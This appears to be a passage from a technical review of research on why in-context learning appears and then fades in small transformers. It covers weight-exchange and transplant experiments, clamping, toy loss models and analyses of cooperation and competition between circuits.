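Both experiments include networks that combine an older first half with the final second half. Replacing only the second half tests this combination at every stage of training. Keeping the first half fixed tests it at fewer stages, but also pairs that first half with every second half from between the chosen checkpoint and the end of training. These extra pairings rule out the possibility that the second layer changed its function partway through training and later changed it back.

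### What the exchanges establish

The experiments support the conclusion that, once the second layer has formed, changes in it have little effect on which strategy the network uses. With the final second half in place throughout, the CIWL score still rises only as the first half develops. With the first half fixed, further training of the second half doesn't raise the score. This suggests that, during the handover, the network learns the 12,800 associations between images and labels mostly in the input embeddings and the first layer, rather than in the second-layer heads that do the copying. Those heads could still handle the associations in superposition, because each may compare a different low-dimensional projection of the same label code with the query.

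Whether the second-layer heads are still induction heads at the end of training depends on the definition. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, which includes attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Singh and colleagues measured how much more each second-layer head attended, in Flip sequences, to the label that ICL would choose than to the other label. This difference became positive as the induction circuits formed and later became negative, so by the end the heads no longer meet the behavioural definition. The exchange of weights shows that the same heads would meet it again with the first layer from earlier in training. Singh and colleagues still call them induction heads that have become part of a different strategy. They use the term for the head's own computation, whereas the behavioural definition also depends on the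 layers before it.

The experiments don't show that the second layer stays the same throughout training. During the initial flat period, the original and combined networks behave differently because the second layer has not yet formed. Even afterward, its weights may keep changing in ways that don't affect the scores on these test sequences.

The experiments also divide the network only into halves, and the half with the first-layer heads includes the label embeddings and position vectors. A change in any of these could in principle change the strategy. The evidence that the heads are responsible comes from their attention patterns and from experiments that switched heads off or blocked their attention to the previous token.

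The 2025 experiments always took both halves from the same run, so they don't show that one network's second layer would work in another. Singh's thesis describes a related problem with networks that had to use ICL. Singh trained three of them from different initial weights, then trained a new network on top of each one's finished first layer. The new network learned much faster when it shared its initial weights with the network that supplied the first layer. The initial weights seem to influence which directions in the residual stream the two layers use to exchange information, so a second layer may read keys from directions where a first layer from another run doesn't write them.

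Each exchange causally tests how a particular checkpoint works, because it changes the weights and measures the result. But it doesn't show what made training change the first layer, or how the second layer affected that process. The thesis classes both exchanges as progress measures, which track part of a network through its normal training. Such measures can mislead about cause and effect during training. In the 2024 network, they suggested that the part of the induction circuit that copies labels formed abruptly. But when Singh fixed the matching part in its finished form and trained the rest, copying developed smoothly. Singh bases claims about how one strategy helps the other to form on experiments that hold transplanted second-layer weights fixed during training.

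Neither exchange, as Singh and colleagues describe them, combines a late first layer with an early second layer. If a second layer from the peak of ICL could carry out CIWL as soon as it received the final first layer's output, this would show that the second layer could already support both strategies before the handover. The existing tests instead show that the final second layer can still support ICL.

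### Labels as prototypes

The exchange experiments make it more plausible that, as Singh and colleagues suggest, the first layer learns to turn each label into a prototype of its class. The final second layer can match the query with information from a real drawing, supplied by an early first layer, or with a code derived from the label, supplied by the final first layer. The two kinds of information must therefore have similar effects on the second layer's keys, but they need not be similar in any other respect. The key at the correct label only has to score higher with the query than the key at the other label. A code that scores well with drawings of X would work even if it were quite different from an average drawing of X, and with only two labels to compare, it could be fairly crude.

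Singh and colleagues give two reasons why the prototype account is hard to check directly. First, the network could rotate the directions in which the first layer writes its information without changing its behaviour, as long as the second layer's weights rotated to match. The individual directions therefore have no fixed meaning to compare with a prototype. The second reason is superposition. If many classes share the same few dimensions and several heads, the code that one head produces for a label may show only part of what the second layer uses. The prototype account remains a hypothesis about the algorithm, but the evidence for the switch in the first layer's attention and for the reuse of the second layer doesn't depend on it.

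### Where the handover occurs and where it doesn't

The change in behaviour was consistent across random seeds, apart from its timing. But Singh and colleagues identified the three previous-token heads in a single main run, and those heads' index numbers mean nothing in other runs. The similar curves across seeds make a shared mechanism likely, but they aren't separate tests of it.

The need for learned position vectors is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues suspect that the alternatives they tried, fixed sinusoidal vectors and rotary embeddings (which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position), make previous-token heads hard to learn. But their 2024 network, which also had two attention-only layers, learned induction heads with rotary embeddings, so rotary embeddings don't make previous-token heads impossible. On the 2025 task, these heads may form too slowly to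 appear before CIWL, though the two tasks also differed in their numbers of classes and drawings.

The training data also determined whether there was a period of ICL to give way.

| Network | Classes | Drawings per class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 12,800 | 20 | ICL dominates for a time, then fades |
| Attention only | 1,600 | 20 | ICL appears and fades more weakly, without dominating CIWL |
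| Attention only | 1,600 | 5 | ICL does not emerge |
| With MLPs | 12,800 | 20 | Much the same as without MLPs |
| With MLPs | 12,800 | 5 | ICL fades, then returns |

Singh and colleagues think that with fewer classes, CIWL forms too quickly for ICL to develop. In the simplified model, βp would become large before the first layer learned to attend to the previous image. This would explain why ICL weakens or disappears without any change in the second layer's ability to match and copy.

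The return of ICL in the network with MLPs is harder to explain. It didn't happen in the attention-only network trained on the same data. The return means that CIWL isn't always the last strategy to take control, and that a network that appears to have settled may switch again if training continues. MLPs can also transform the information at a label position, so the strategy could change in the MLPs as well as in the attention heads. The account of the first-layer switch comes from attention-only networks and may not hold for networks with MLPs.

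The same caution applies to larger networks. ICL also faded in the 12-layer networks that Singh and colleagues trained in 2023, but networks that deep can prepare keys in many places before a later head uses them. Testing whether they also keep their induction heads while changing the heads' inputs would require swapping weights at many possible cut points or tracing the inputs to particular heads.

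## How the memory-based strategy helps the in-context one to form

The two-layer network ends up using context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) and could in principle learn it directly, so it is unclear why in-context learning (ICL) appears first. One possible explanation is that ICL is easy to learn and lasts only until the network has learned CIWL. Singh and colleagues tested this by training the same network on data that only ICL can solve. They kept the 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings each, but gave the classes new labels in every sequence. The label beside the matching image was always correct for that sequence, but the network had no fixed class labels to memorise for CIWL.

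On this ICL-only data, the network's loss fell to about 0.7, the level of guessing between the two labels in the context, and then hardly moved. This plateau greatly slowed learning in a run that Singh and colleagues plotted for about 60 million sequences. On the normal training data, in which every class keeps its label, ICL had formed by about 3 million sequences. ICL therefore formed more easily when the network could also use the memory-based strategy.

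### Why ICL is slow to form on its own

Singh and colleagues had already studied a shorter plateau of the same kind in 2024, in a network that could only use ICL. They divided the induction circuit into steps, such as attending to the previous token, matching the query with the keys, and copying the label.

Researchers developed a method called clamping to find out how one step affects the learning of another, which switching off parts of a trained network does not reveal. The method was inspired by optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control living neurons. The researchers held some steps in their finished form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. For example, they clamped the matching step by fixing a second-layer head's attention at 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else.

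| Steps held in finished form | What the network still had to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | Second-layer matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and second-layer matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
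| First layer and copying | Second-layer matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| All the matching, including the first layer | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The plateau disappeared only when the network had a single part left to learn. Singh and colleagues concluded that the circuit has three interacting parts: the first layer's retrieval of the previous token, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output.

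A small model shows why three such parts produce a plateau. Singh and colleagues represented them by three vectors whose product has to equal a target. If we replace the vectors with single numbers a, b and c and set the target to 1, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) · bc

and changes b and c in the same way. When b and c are close to zero, improving a makes almost no difference to the product, so a hardly moves. If all three start at 0.01, they take about 98 units of time to reach 0.5. With c already at 1, a and b need only about 4 units, and with both b and c at 1, a needs about 0.7.

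When Singh and colleagues increased the number of classes, the network learned matching more slowly but copying just as fast. When they increased the number of labels, copying became much harder to learn, but matching didn't. Their 2024 network had only 50 classes and five labels, and it left its plateau within a million sequences. With 12,800 classes, the plateau should last much longer.

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a recall task that an induction head solves, and the length of the plateau grew roughly as the number of distinct tokens to the power of 0.79. At that rate, going from 50 to 12,800 tokens would lengthen it about 80 times, turning a plateau of half a million sequences into one of 40 million. Their tokens had no variants like the different drawings of a character, so this estimate is accurate to an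 order of magnitude at best.

Matching and copying both take place in the second layer and the output matrix, and CIWL needs them too.

### Training with a second layer from another run

If the second layer is the bottleneck, a network that starts with a trained one should learn ICL quickly. Singh and colleagues took the second layer and output matrix from the end of a normal run, when the network relied on CIWL, and held them fixed while training the rest of the network on ICL-only data. ICL formed rapidly. The first layer only had to learn to attend to the previous image and write the result where the second layer would read it.

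This result doesn't show that learning CIWL helps, because the normal run had gone through a period of ICL that may have shaped its second layer. The researchers therefore trained another network only on sequences like those in the CIWL test, such as Y 24, Z 26, X, where 24 is the label of X. The context never contains an image of the query's class, so ICL doesn't help on this data. They then repeated the experiment using the second layer and output matrix from different points in that run.

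| Source of the fixed second layer and output matrix | ICL on ICL-only data |
|---|---|
| None (the whole network trains from scratch) | Forms very slowly |
| End of a normal run | Forms quickly |
| CIWL-only run, before about 9.8 million sequences | Does not form |
| CIWL-only run, from about 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | Forms |
| CIWL-only run, after about 31.5 million sequences | Does not form |

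The middle window is the best evidence for cooperation. The second layers from this window made ICL learnable, even though they had never been part of a network that could gain anything from ICL. Before the window, the second layer had presumably not yet learned to match and copy well enough. Singh and colleagues suspect that after the window it had become too specialised for CIWL.

The simplified model of the second-layer head suggests what that specialisation could be. In this model, m is the match between two drawings of a class, and p is the match between a drawing and the code for its label. ICL needs a strong m, while CIWL needs only a strong p. On CIWL-only data, m might grow along with p at first, because both use the same queries, but nothing in the data would then keep m from fading. This is a guess about the mechanism.

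The second layer taken from the end of the normal run was still usable for ICL, but second layers taken late in the CIWL-only run were not. An early period of ICL may have a lasting effect on the second layer. But the main plots of the normal run cover only about 20 million sequences, so its final second layer may simply have been taken before the point in training when second layers stop being usable for ICL.

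The window's position and width are also less certain than the two figures suggest. Singh and colleagues found its edges by binary search in one CIWL-only run, which gives exact edges only if the usable checkpoints form one unbroken stretch. The initial weights, which mattered when Singh transplanted first layers, may also affect which transplants succeed. Each transplant included the output matrix, which converts the copied information into label scores, so part of the benefit could come from that matrix rather than from the attention heads.

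### Help from a strategy that forms later

On normal data, ICL is close to its peak by about 3 million sequences, well before CIWL takes over. In the CIWL-only run, the second layer became usable only after about 9.8 million sequences. So CIWL can't help ICL form simply by finishing the second layer first.

Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. A transplanted second layer stays frozen, so a half-built one can't improve. On normal data, it could keep learning and might already help while half-built. So 9.8 million sequences is a late estimate of when learning CIWL begins to benefit ICL.

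Singh and colleagues suggest that CIWL slowly forms while ICL emerges. In the simplified model, the correct label on normal data receives a score of αm + βp, where α is the first layer's attention to the previous image and β its attention to the label itself. Better matching or copying in the second layer raises this score through both terms. On ICL-only data, the label's own code carries no information about the answer, so the second layer can learn only through αm, which is weak until the first layer attends to the previous image. Singh and colleagues call the effect "backwards hysteresis". Here a strategy that dominates later affects how an earlier one forms, whereas hysteresis usually means that a system's past affects its present state.

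CIWL helps ICL form only before CIWL itself has fully formed. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues took whole networks from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on normal data. Networks from early in that run developed ICL for a while before CIWL took over again, but networks in which CIWL had fully formed never did.

This is probably because the loss is close to zero once CIWL gives the correct label a probability near 1, so the training signal that might build an ICL circuit is very weak. The second layer may still be able to support ICL at that point, as the transplants from inside the window show, but training barely pushes the first layer to supply the information.

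### Useful, on the way and fast

Singh and colleagues give three conditions for ICL to appear temporarily. It must reduce the training loss, lie close to the path by which a two-layer network learns CIWL, and be fast compared with CIWL.

ICL is useful on the normal data because the context always contains an image of the query's class with its correct label. But being useful isn't enough for ICL to emerge quickly. On ICL-only data, the network learns ICL very slowly even though no other strategy is useful. On normal data with 1,600 classes and five drawings each, ICL doesn't emerge at all.

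The shared second layer and the transplant window are evidence that ICL is on the way to CIWL. "Near the way" would be more accurate, since a network can reach CIWL without going through ICL. How near ICL is to that path also depends on the architecture, since ICL doesn't emerge in the two-layer network without learned position vectors. A partly formed second layer helps little if the first layer can't easily learn to attend to the previous token.

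The third condition fits the finding that ICL is weaker or absent when there are fewer classes, and so fewer associations for CIWL to learn. It also fits the experiment that switched CIWL-only networks to normal data. But on ICL-only data, ICL stalls for a long time, whereas CIWL dominates within about 20 million sequences even when ICL can't form. ICL overtakes CIWL only when the network can learn both, so its speed depends on being on the way to CIWL.

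An account based purely on competition would leave out the in-context strategy's dependence on the memory-based one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains transience as a trade-off between how well a solution predicts the training data and how complex it is. A simple general rule could then come before a more complicated memorised one. This may partly explain the order, but it doesn't explain why the network learns the same simple rule so slowly when no other strategy is available.

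### Two explanations that the experiments rule out

The network does not have to pass through ICL to reach CIWL. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, CIWL developed almost as usual without ICL. Some researchers have proposed for other tasks that early ICL speeds up later memorisation, but if that were true here, CIWL should have developed noticeably more slowly without ICL. CIWL therefore seems to help ICL much more than ICL helps CIWL, although the term "coopetition" suggests that both benefit.

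The researchers also found evidence against the other explanation, that ICL appears early because the network happens to start near it, then fades as training moves the weights away. A large network may contain a small group of components, called a lottery ticket, whose random initial weights are close to a solution. But ICL appeared and faded with every set of initial weights the researchers tried, and switching off first-layer heads 1, 4 and 7 from the start of training only delayed ICL.

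That experiment removed only three of the eight first-layer heads, and another head could also have had lucky initial weights. Singh and colleagues found something similar in the second layer of the 2024 network. When they trained it with only one second-layer head active at a time, each of the eight heads learned the task, though at different times. Initial weights seem to affect which heads form the circuit and when, but not whether it forms. The ICL-only run is further evidence against the luck explanation, because a network that began close to an ICL solution should have found it quickly there too.

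### Beyond one network and one task

Transformers can learn ICL without help from memorisation. The 2024 network did so with 50 classes, and so did the two-layer transformers of Muşat and colleagues, whose items and labels were new random vectors in every sequence. In their analysis, for a context with N item-label pairs, the output stage emerges first, after a training time proportional to N. The second layer's matching emerges next and the first layer's attention to the previous item last, both after a training time proportional to N².

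An untrained network can start this process because it spreads its attention evenly. The second layer then returns an average of everything in the context, including the right label, so the output stage can learn from it. Once the second layer can match and the output stage works, the first layer learns quickly because it receives a strong training signal. Singh and colleagues created this situation by transplanting a finished second layer. The context in their task has only two pairs, so its length can't explain their long plateau. The number of classes and labels is a more likely cause. Cooperation with CIWL may therefore matter most when matching and copying are hard to learn.

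Repetition in the data offers a partly different explanation for why ICL forms faster on normal data than on ICL-only data. Normal data repeats the same 12,800 class-label pairs, whereas ICL-only data has about 164 million possible pairs if any class can take any label. Zucchet and colleagues found that induction heads emerged about twice as fast when two tokens served as the query more often than the rest across training sequences, and about four times as fast when they repeated the query within its context. Normal and ICL-only sequences both show the query's class exactly once in the context, so of these two kinds of repetition, only repetition across sequences might explain part of the difference in speed. It would not explain the transplant results, since those networks all trained on the same ICL-only data.

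*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that tasks can help each other through shared parts. They trained transformers to infer a hidden function from up to 119 worked examples in the context. In one task, the answer was the product of two of the input's ten coordinates, and the network had to infer which two. Trained on this task alone, the network was still on its loss plateau after a million steps. Trained on it together with one other task, the network escaped after 26,500 steps on average, and with five others after 2,300. The total batch size stayed the same, so each task took less time even with fewer examples per step. Two other sequence models, Mamba and Hyena, also escaped their plateaus sooner when trained on several tasks.

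Kim and colleagues then trained a network on one task until it left the plateau and switched it to a different one. The plateau on the second task was shorter, which suggests that the tasks share a part that is slow to learn. That part isn't just an induction head, because networks that first learned a retrieval task, which an induction head solves, gained little on the other tasks. The shared part has not been identified. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simplified attention model and in GPT-2, where the overall loss began to fall only after the network had learned the components its tasks share.

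All the tasks in these experiments require ICL, so ICL and memory don't compete to solve any of them. The results make it more plausible that shared parts speed up learning in general, but they don't test whether memorisation helps ICL form. Kim and colleagues also found an exception, a task built from random automata (simple machines that move between states). Adding it shortened the other tasks' plateaus but not its own, so the help went in one direction, as it did between CIWL and ICL.

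Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form in language models, regardless of model size. How often and how reliably pairs of adjacent tokens repeat strongly affects whether the heads form. These results are compatible with cooperation between the two strategies but don't test it. In ordinary text, a pair such as "New York" recurs both within a document and across many documents, so copying from the context and remembering often give the same prediction, as they do on the two-layer network's normal data. The counterpart of the ICL-only run would be a language model trained on text whose pairs repeat within each document but never across documents.

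## Mathematical models of circuits that share parts and compete

In the two-layer network, in-context learning (ICL) and context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) use the same second-layer heads and compete for the first layer. Singh and colleagues wrote a small loss function with these features to test whether they are enough to make ICL appear early and then fade. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for the training of a simplified transformer. Memorising helps ICL to form in the first model but holds it back in the second, mainly because the models connect the memory to the rest of the network differently.

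### A loss function for two mechanisms

Singh and colleagues' 2024 model of the induction circuit has three vectors, a, b and c, and the circuit works only when the product of all three is right. The 2025 model adds a fourth vector, d. ICL uses a, b and c, while CIWL uses d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the matching and copying in the second layer. The vectors a and d represent competing uses of the first layer, in which a label attends either to the image before it (a) or to itself (d).

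Gradient descent adjusts all four vectors to reduce the loss

L = (E_ICL + μ) × E_CIWL + α‖a⊗d‖²

where the two errors are

E_ICL = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E_CIWL = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

The starred vectors are the targets. The product a⊗b⊗c is a table of every product of one entry from each vector, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a table's entries.

The errors are multiplied because either strategy alone can solve the training task, whereas adding them would require the network to learn both. The constant μ gives CIWL a long-run advantage, because ICL alone leaves a loss of μ × E_CIWL even when it is perfect. The last term penalises a network for having both a and d, just as a first-layer head can't give all its attention to two places. The strength α of this term is unrelated to the attention share α in the simplified model of the second-layer head.

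Suppose we scale every target to have squared norm 1, set b and c to their targets, and choose μ = α = 0.1, the values Singh and colleagues used.

| What the network has learned | E_ICL | E_CIWL | First term | Competition term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| ICL only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

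Learning ICL removes more than 90% of the initial loss, and adding CIWL while keeping ICL does not reduce the loss further. Only CIWL on its own removes all of it.

### Why ICL comes first and then gives way

In the simulations, a, b and c have 20 entries each and d has 160. Singh and colleagues made d larger so that it would learn more slowly, as CIWL does with its 12,800 associations. They scale each squared norm by the size of its table, which has 8,000 entries for ICL and 64,000 for CIWL. If this scaling is a simple average, the gradient for each entry of d is about an eighth of that for an entry of a, so a reaches its target first.

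ICL then slows CIWL further. The gradient that moves d towards its target is proportional to E_ICL + μ, which falls from 1.1 to 0.1 as ICL forms. The sum stays above zero because μ leaves some loss that only CIWL can remove.

To follow the handover, keep b and c at their targets, and let x be the fraction of a\* and y the fraction of d\* that the network has learned. The loss becomes

L = ((1 − x)² + 0.1)(1 − y)² + 0.1x²y²

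With ICL complete and no CIWL, x = 1 and y = 0, and the loss is 0.1. If x stays at 1, the loss is lowest at y = 0.5, where it is 0.05. But once y has grown, x = 1 is no longer the best value, because the force that holds a at its target is proportional to (1 − y)² and weakens as d grows, while the competition term pushes a towards zero. At y = 0.5 the best x is about 0.91. Lowering x weakens the penalty on d, so d grows further, which lowers the best x again. The loss keeps falling until x = 0 and y = 1, where only CIWL remains.

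The product also reproduces an experiment in which Singh and colleagues switched networks that had already learned CIWL to normal data, and the networks did not learn ICL. The gradient that builds *a* is proportional to E_CIWL, so it is zero when CIWL is complete.

The shared vectors explain how CIWL can help ICL earlier in training. Both errors contribute gradients to b and c, so CIWL trains these vectors even while a is still poor. If each vector is a single small number and all four are equal, this slightly more than doubles the initial gradient on b and c. The measured difference between normal and ICL-only data was much larger, so at least in this reduced form, the toy loss predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size.

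### What the simulations produced

Singh and colleagues drew the starting value of every entry from a standard normal distribution and ran the model with 12 random seeds. The ICL error dropped sharply, then later rose again as a returned to zero and d took over. The timing and size of the changes varied, but most seeds followed this pattern.

In some seeds, however, the vectors never left the initial plateau. Singh and colleagues think the likely cause is a saddle point, a region where the gradient is almost zero but the loss is not at a minimum. In the transformer, ICL appeared and faded with every set of initial weights they tried.

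In the simulations, the error for CIWL also rose slightly at about 5,000 iterations, when ICL was nearly complete, before continuing to fall. Singh and colleagues had not noticed this in the transformer, but when they went back to its loss on CIWL test sequences, they found a similar small bump. They suspect that ICL briefly sets CIWL back while forming, though they say they don't fully understand the effect. The equation allows for this, because growth in a both weakens the pull on d and strengthens the competition term. The match is better evidence for the model than a curve fitted to known results, but it is a single small feature and could have another cause.

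The toy loss is a hand-built analogy, and much of what it reproduces was built into its form. Singh and colleagues chose which vectors to share, made d slow and gave CIWL the advantage at the end of training. The competition term is also a weaker constraint than real competition for attention. Doubling the product b⊗c while halving a and d leaves both mechanisms intact but divides the penalty by 16, so the "both" solution would have a loss of about 0.006. Attention in a real head always adds up to 1, so the network can't avoid the conflict by rescaling in this way. The simulated vectors didn't rescale this way either, since a returned to zero.

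### A change in the data that makes ICL last

Under this model, ICL should last if it is learned faster than CIWL and is equally good at the end of training. If μ = 0, ICL alone also brings the loss to zero, so nothing pushes the network toward CIWL once ICL is complete. In 12 simulations with μ = 0, ICL formed first and stayed, while the competition term drove d to zero and the error for CIWL rose.

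ICL was already faster on the normal data, so Singh and colleagues looked for what made it worse in the long run. CIWL matches the query with its label, which is always the same. ICL matches the query with another drawing of the same character, and that drawing varies from sequence to sequence. Singh and colleagues removed this difficulty by putting an exact copy of the query image in the context. Each class still had 20 drawings, so CIWL had to store the same associations as before.

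In the two-layer network, ICL then emerged and persisted, and the Flip score settled at 1. Singh and colleagues repeated the test in the 12-layer networks from their 2023 work, with exact copies of the query in all three context pairs from its class. The Flip score stayed high throughout training and showed no sign of declining. But transience takes much longer in these networks, and even the comparison run on ordinary data had not fully lost ICL when training ended, so a longer run could still show a decline.

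Exact copies also make ICL easier to learn, so the experiment may have changed how fast ICL formed as well as its final accuracy. Speed alone probably does not explain the result, because ICL formed first on the normal data and still faded. The L2 penalty that seemed to preserve ICL in 2023 may have worked in a related way, by discouraging the large weights needed to memorise labels.

Earlier experiments found that more varied drawings favour ICL, which seems to conflict with this result. Variation across the whole dataset slows CIWL by making the associations harder to memorise, while variation between the query and its match in the context makes ICL less accurate. The matched data kept only the first kind of variation. Ordinary text may be closer to the matched data, since a repeated word is usually an exact copy of its earlier occurrence.

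### Training that stays within a few directions

Musat and colleagues began with the weights of a two-layer transformer that has one attention head per layer and no MLPs. The network predicts the label of a query after seeing several item-label pairs. Common tokens come in fixed pairs, as K and 17 do in the labelling task, so the network can memorise them. Rare tokens get a new random vector in every sequence, so the network can find their labels only in the context.

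The central argument uses symmetry. Exchanging one common pair with another throughout the data leaves the probability of each sequence unchanged, so the average gradient affects all common pairs equally. It can only strengthen or weaken general relations between tokens, such as "the same token" or "the usual partner of this token". Because each pair also has a random position offset, the gradient can only act on positional relations within a pair, such as "one step back".

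Musat and colleagues proved that if the weights are a combination of such relations, the average gradient is too. A network that starts in the small space of these combinations therefore stays in it. For their two-layer network the space has 28 directions: four in the first layer, 16 in the second and eight at the output. A 2025 paper by Muşat, the same lead author, and colleagues had found 19 directions for a task in which the network could not memorise anything. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly uses equations for a few weights to describe competition between Markov-chain circuits.

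Only four of the 28 directions grew much during training. Three of them (the previous-token, matching and copying directions) form the same induction circuit as in the 2025 paper. The fourth, the memory direction, makes the output layer map the query directly to its usual partner. It is pure in-weights learning (IWL) because it uses neither attention head.

Musat and colleagues checked these roles by deleting everything except chosen directions from a trained network. They tested ICL using only rare tokens, and IWL using only common tokens in contexts that left out the query's pair.

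| What remained | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 77% | 22% |
| Previous-token, matching and copying | 75% | 10% |
| Memory only | 1% | 99% |
| Any two of the three induction directions | 0–5% | 0–6% |

The memory is almost perfect by itself, yet the whole network scores only 22% on the IWL test. The induction circuit probably copies a wrong label from the context and outweighs the memory. Musat and colleagues also trained the network with its weights forced back onto the four directions after every step, and its learning curves closely matched those of the unrestricted network.

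### How memorising weakens the signal for induction

In the main run, the memory direction reached full strength well before the three induction directions had grown much. Musat and colleagues then asked how much training signal remains for the induction circuit once the memory is in place. The amount depends on f_r, the probability that a token is rare, and f_v, how often the correct answer to a common query differs from the query's usual partner. If "New" usually comes before "York", f_v is how often the answer is something else, such as "Jersey".

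With a fully formed memory,

gradient for induction ≈ [f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v] × gradient without the memory

The formula follows from sorting the queries into three groups. Rare queries make up a fraction f_r of the data. The memory has no answer for them, so the induction circuit gets its full gradient. Common queries with their usual partner make up a fraction (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v). The memory already gives the right answer for them, so the loss is close to zero and the induction circuit gets almost no gradient. Common queries with an unusual partner make up a fraction (1 − f_r)f_v. The memory supports the wrong answer for them, so the induction circuit again gets its full gradient.

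Suppose f_r = f_v = 0.1. Then 10% of queries are rare tokens, 81% are common tokens paired with their usual partner, and 9% are common tokens paired with an unusual one. The memory multiplies the gradient for induction by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is about a fivefold reduction. The reduction is larger when rare tokens and unusual partners are less common.

The theorem is exact only in the limit of a very strong memory and a very large vocabulary. It also assumes that none of the irrelevant pairs in the context contains the query's usual partner. When the data don't guarantee this, the proof has an additional error of order N(1 − f_r)/C, where N is the number of pairs in the context and C is the number of common tokens. Musat and colleagues used four pairs and 16 common tokens, so with f_r = 0.1 that error would be of order 0.2, about as large as the factor itself. A network this small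 might therefore not show a clear fivefold reduction.

The main run is also a weak test of the theorem because memorising could have reduced the gradient for induction by at most 10%. Its tokens were rare 90% of the time and common tokens always kept their usual partner, so the predicted factor is 0.9. The run shows the memory forming first, but a strong test of the reduction needs data with far fewer rare tokens.

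### Repetition strengthens the signal

Burstiness has the opposite effect. Let B be the number of times the relevant pair appears among the N pairs in the context. Each copy gives the induction circuit the same evidence, while the irrelevant pairs give no consistent push and cancel out on average. Musat and colleagues proved that when N is much larger than B,

gradient with B copies = B × gradient with one copy × (1 + a correction of order B/N)

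Two copies among 100 pairs therefore double the gradient, to within a few per cent. The factor for memorising doesn't depend on B, so the two effects multiply. Five copies would almost cancel the cut in the earlier example, because 5 × 0.19 = 0.95.

The theorem helps explain why Chan and colleagues found that bursty sequences favour ICL. But three of the eight pairs in their bursty sequences were relevant, so B/N was too large for exact proportionality. The 2025 paper by Muşat and colleagues had suggested a different reason, that burstiness shortens the effective context by bringing items of the same class closer together. Since an induction head's formation time grows with the square of the context length, both effects would make it form faster.

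### Three induction circuits in three layers

A three-layer network with one head per layer can form three different induction circuits, because any two of its layers can supply the two heads each circuit needs.

| Circuit | Layer that attends to the previous token | Layer that matches and copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

All three circuits carry out the same strategy, so behavioural tests can't distinguish them. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such networks on rare tokens only, which rules out memorising. They varied the initial strength of two directions, one for matching in layer 2 (circuit 1–2) and one for matching in layer 3 (circuit 2–3). After training, they kept one circuit at a time and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

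A large initial value for a circuit's own part didn't always predict that the circuit would win. Circuit 2–3 tended to win when its matching direction started strong, but circuit 1–3 benefited from strong matching in layer 2, which it doesn't use. Circuit 1–2 seemed to need both directions to start strong, including circuit 2–3's.

Musat and colleagues explain this by cooperation and competition between circuits. Circuits 1–2 and 1–3 cooperate because both use the layer 1 head to attend to the previous token, and they do their matching in different layers. Circuit 2–3 competes with both because it needs the heads in layers 2 and 3 for different jobs, so a strong start for 2–3 may help 1–2 indirectly by holding back 1–3. The boundaries between the regions where each circuit wins fit this account, since they were sharp between 2–3 and each of the other circuits but not between 1–2 and 1–3.

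Circuits that share a part can still compete. Circuits 1–3 and 2–3 both read their answer from the layer 3 head, but they compete because each needs that head to match against different information. In Singh and colleagues' network, the strategies share matching and copying but compete over the first layer. In the three-layer network, the cooperating circuits share the first layer but match separately. Whether circuits cooperate seems to depend on whether they need a shared head to do the same thing.

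The three-layer experiment is narrow because Musat and colleagues restricted training to seven directions, five of which started at zero. They regard their account as a possible explanation, supported by the training curves of 12 networks. In a full network, other directions could change which circuit wins.

### Why memorising helps in one model and hinders in the other

Singh and colleagues found that ICL forms less easily on ICL-only data than on normal data, but the gradient factor in the formula from Musat and colleagues, taken alone, implies the opposite. On normal data, every class keeps its label, so f_r = 0 and f_v = 0, and a completed memory would cut the gradient for induction to zero. On ICL-only data, the labels change in every sequence, so no class has a usual label and the induction circuit gets its full gradient.

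The formula compares two networks with the same induction weights, one with a finished memory and one without. It doesn't cover how learning the memory may already have changed those weights. In the network of Musat and colleagues, learning the memory couldn't have helped the induction weights much, because the memory runs directly from the query token to the output and skips both heads. The output layer holds both the memory and the copying direction, but they read from separate parts of the residual stream, so strengthening one does not train the other.

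CIWL takes a longer route through the second layer, so a network that learns it also builds parts that ICL needs, as the transplant experiments showed.

The toy loss has both effects. Early in training, CIWL helps to train b and c. Later, the gradient for a shrinks in proportion to E_CIWL, so when this error has fallen to 0.19, the gradient is about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. In both models, ICL has little to gain late in training, once the memory is finished. The models differ early in training because only the toy loss has shared parts.

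The speed of memorising also affects whether ICL develops. Musat and colleagues assume that token vectors are orthogonal, so their network can store all its associations without interference, and the symmetry lets one number describe the strength of them all. Singh and colleagues' network has to fit 12,800 associations into a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it memorises them slowly. This gives ICL time to develop before memorisation removes the signal that trains ICL.

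| | Toy loss | Musat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the equations describe | Four vectors that stand for circuit parts | The weights of a simplified transformer |
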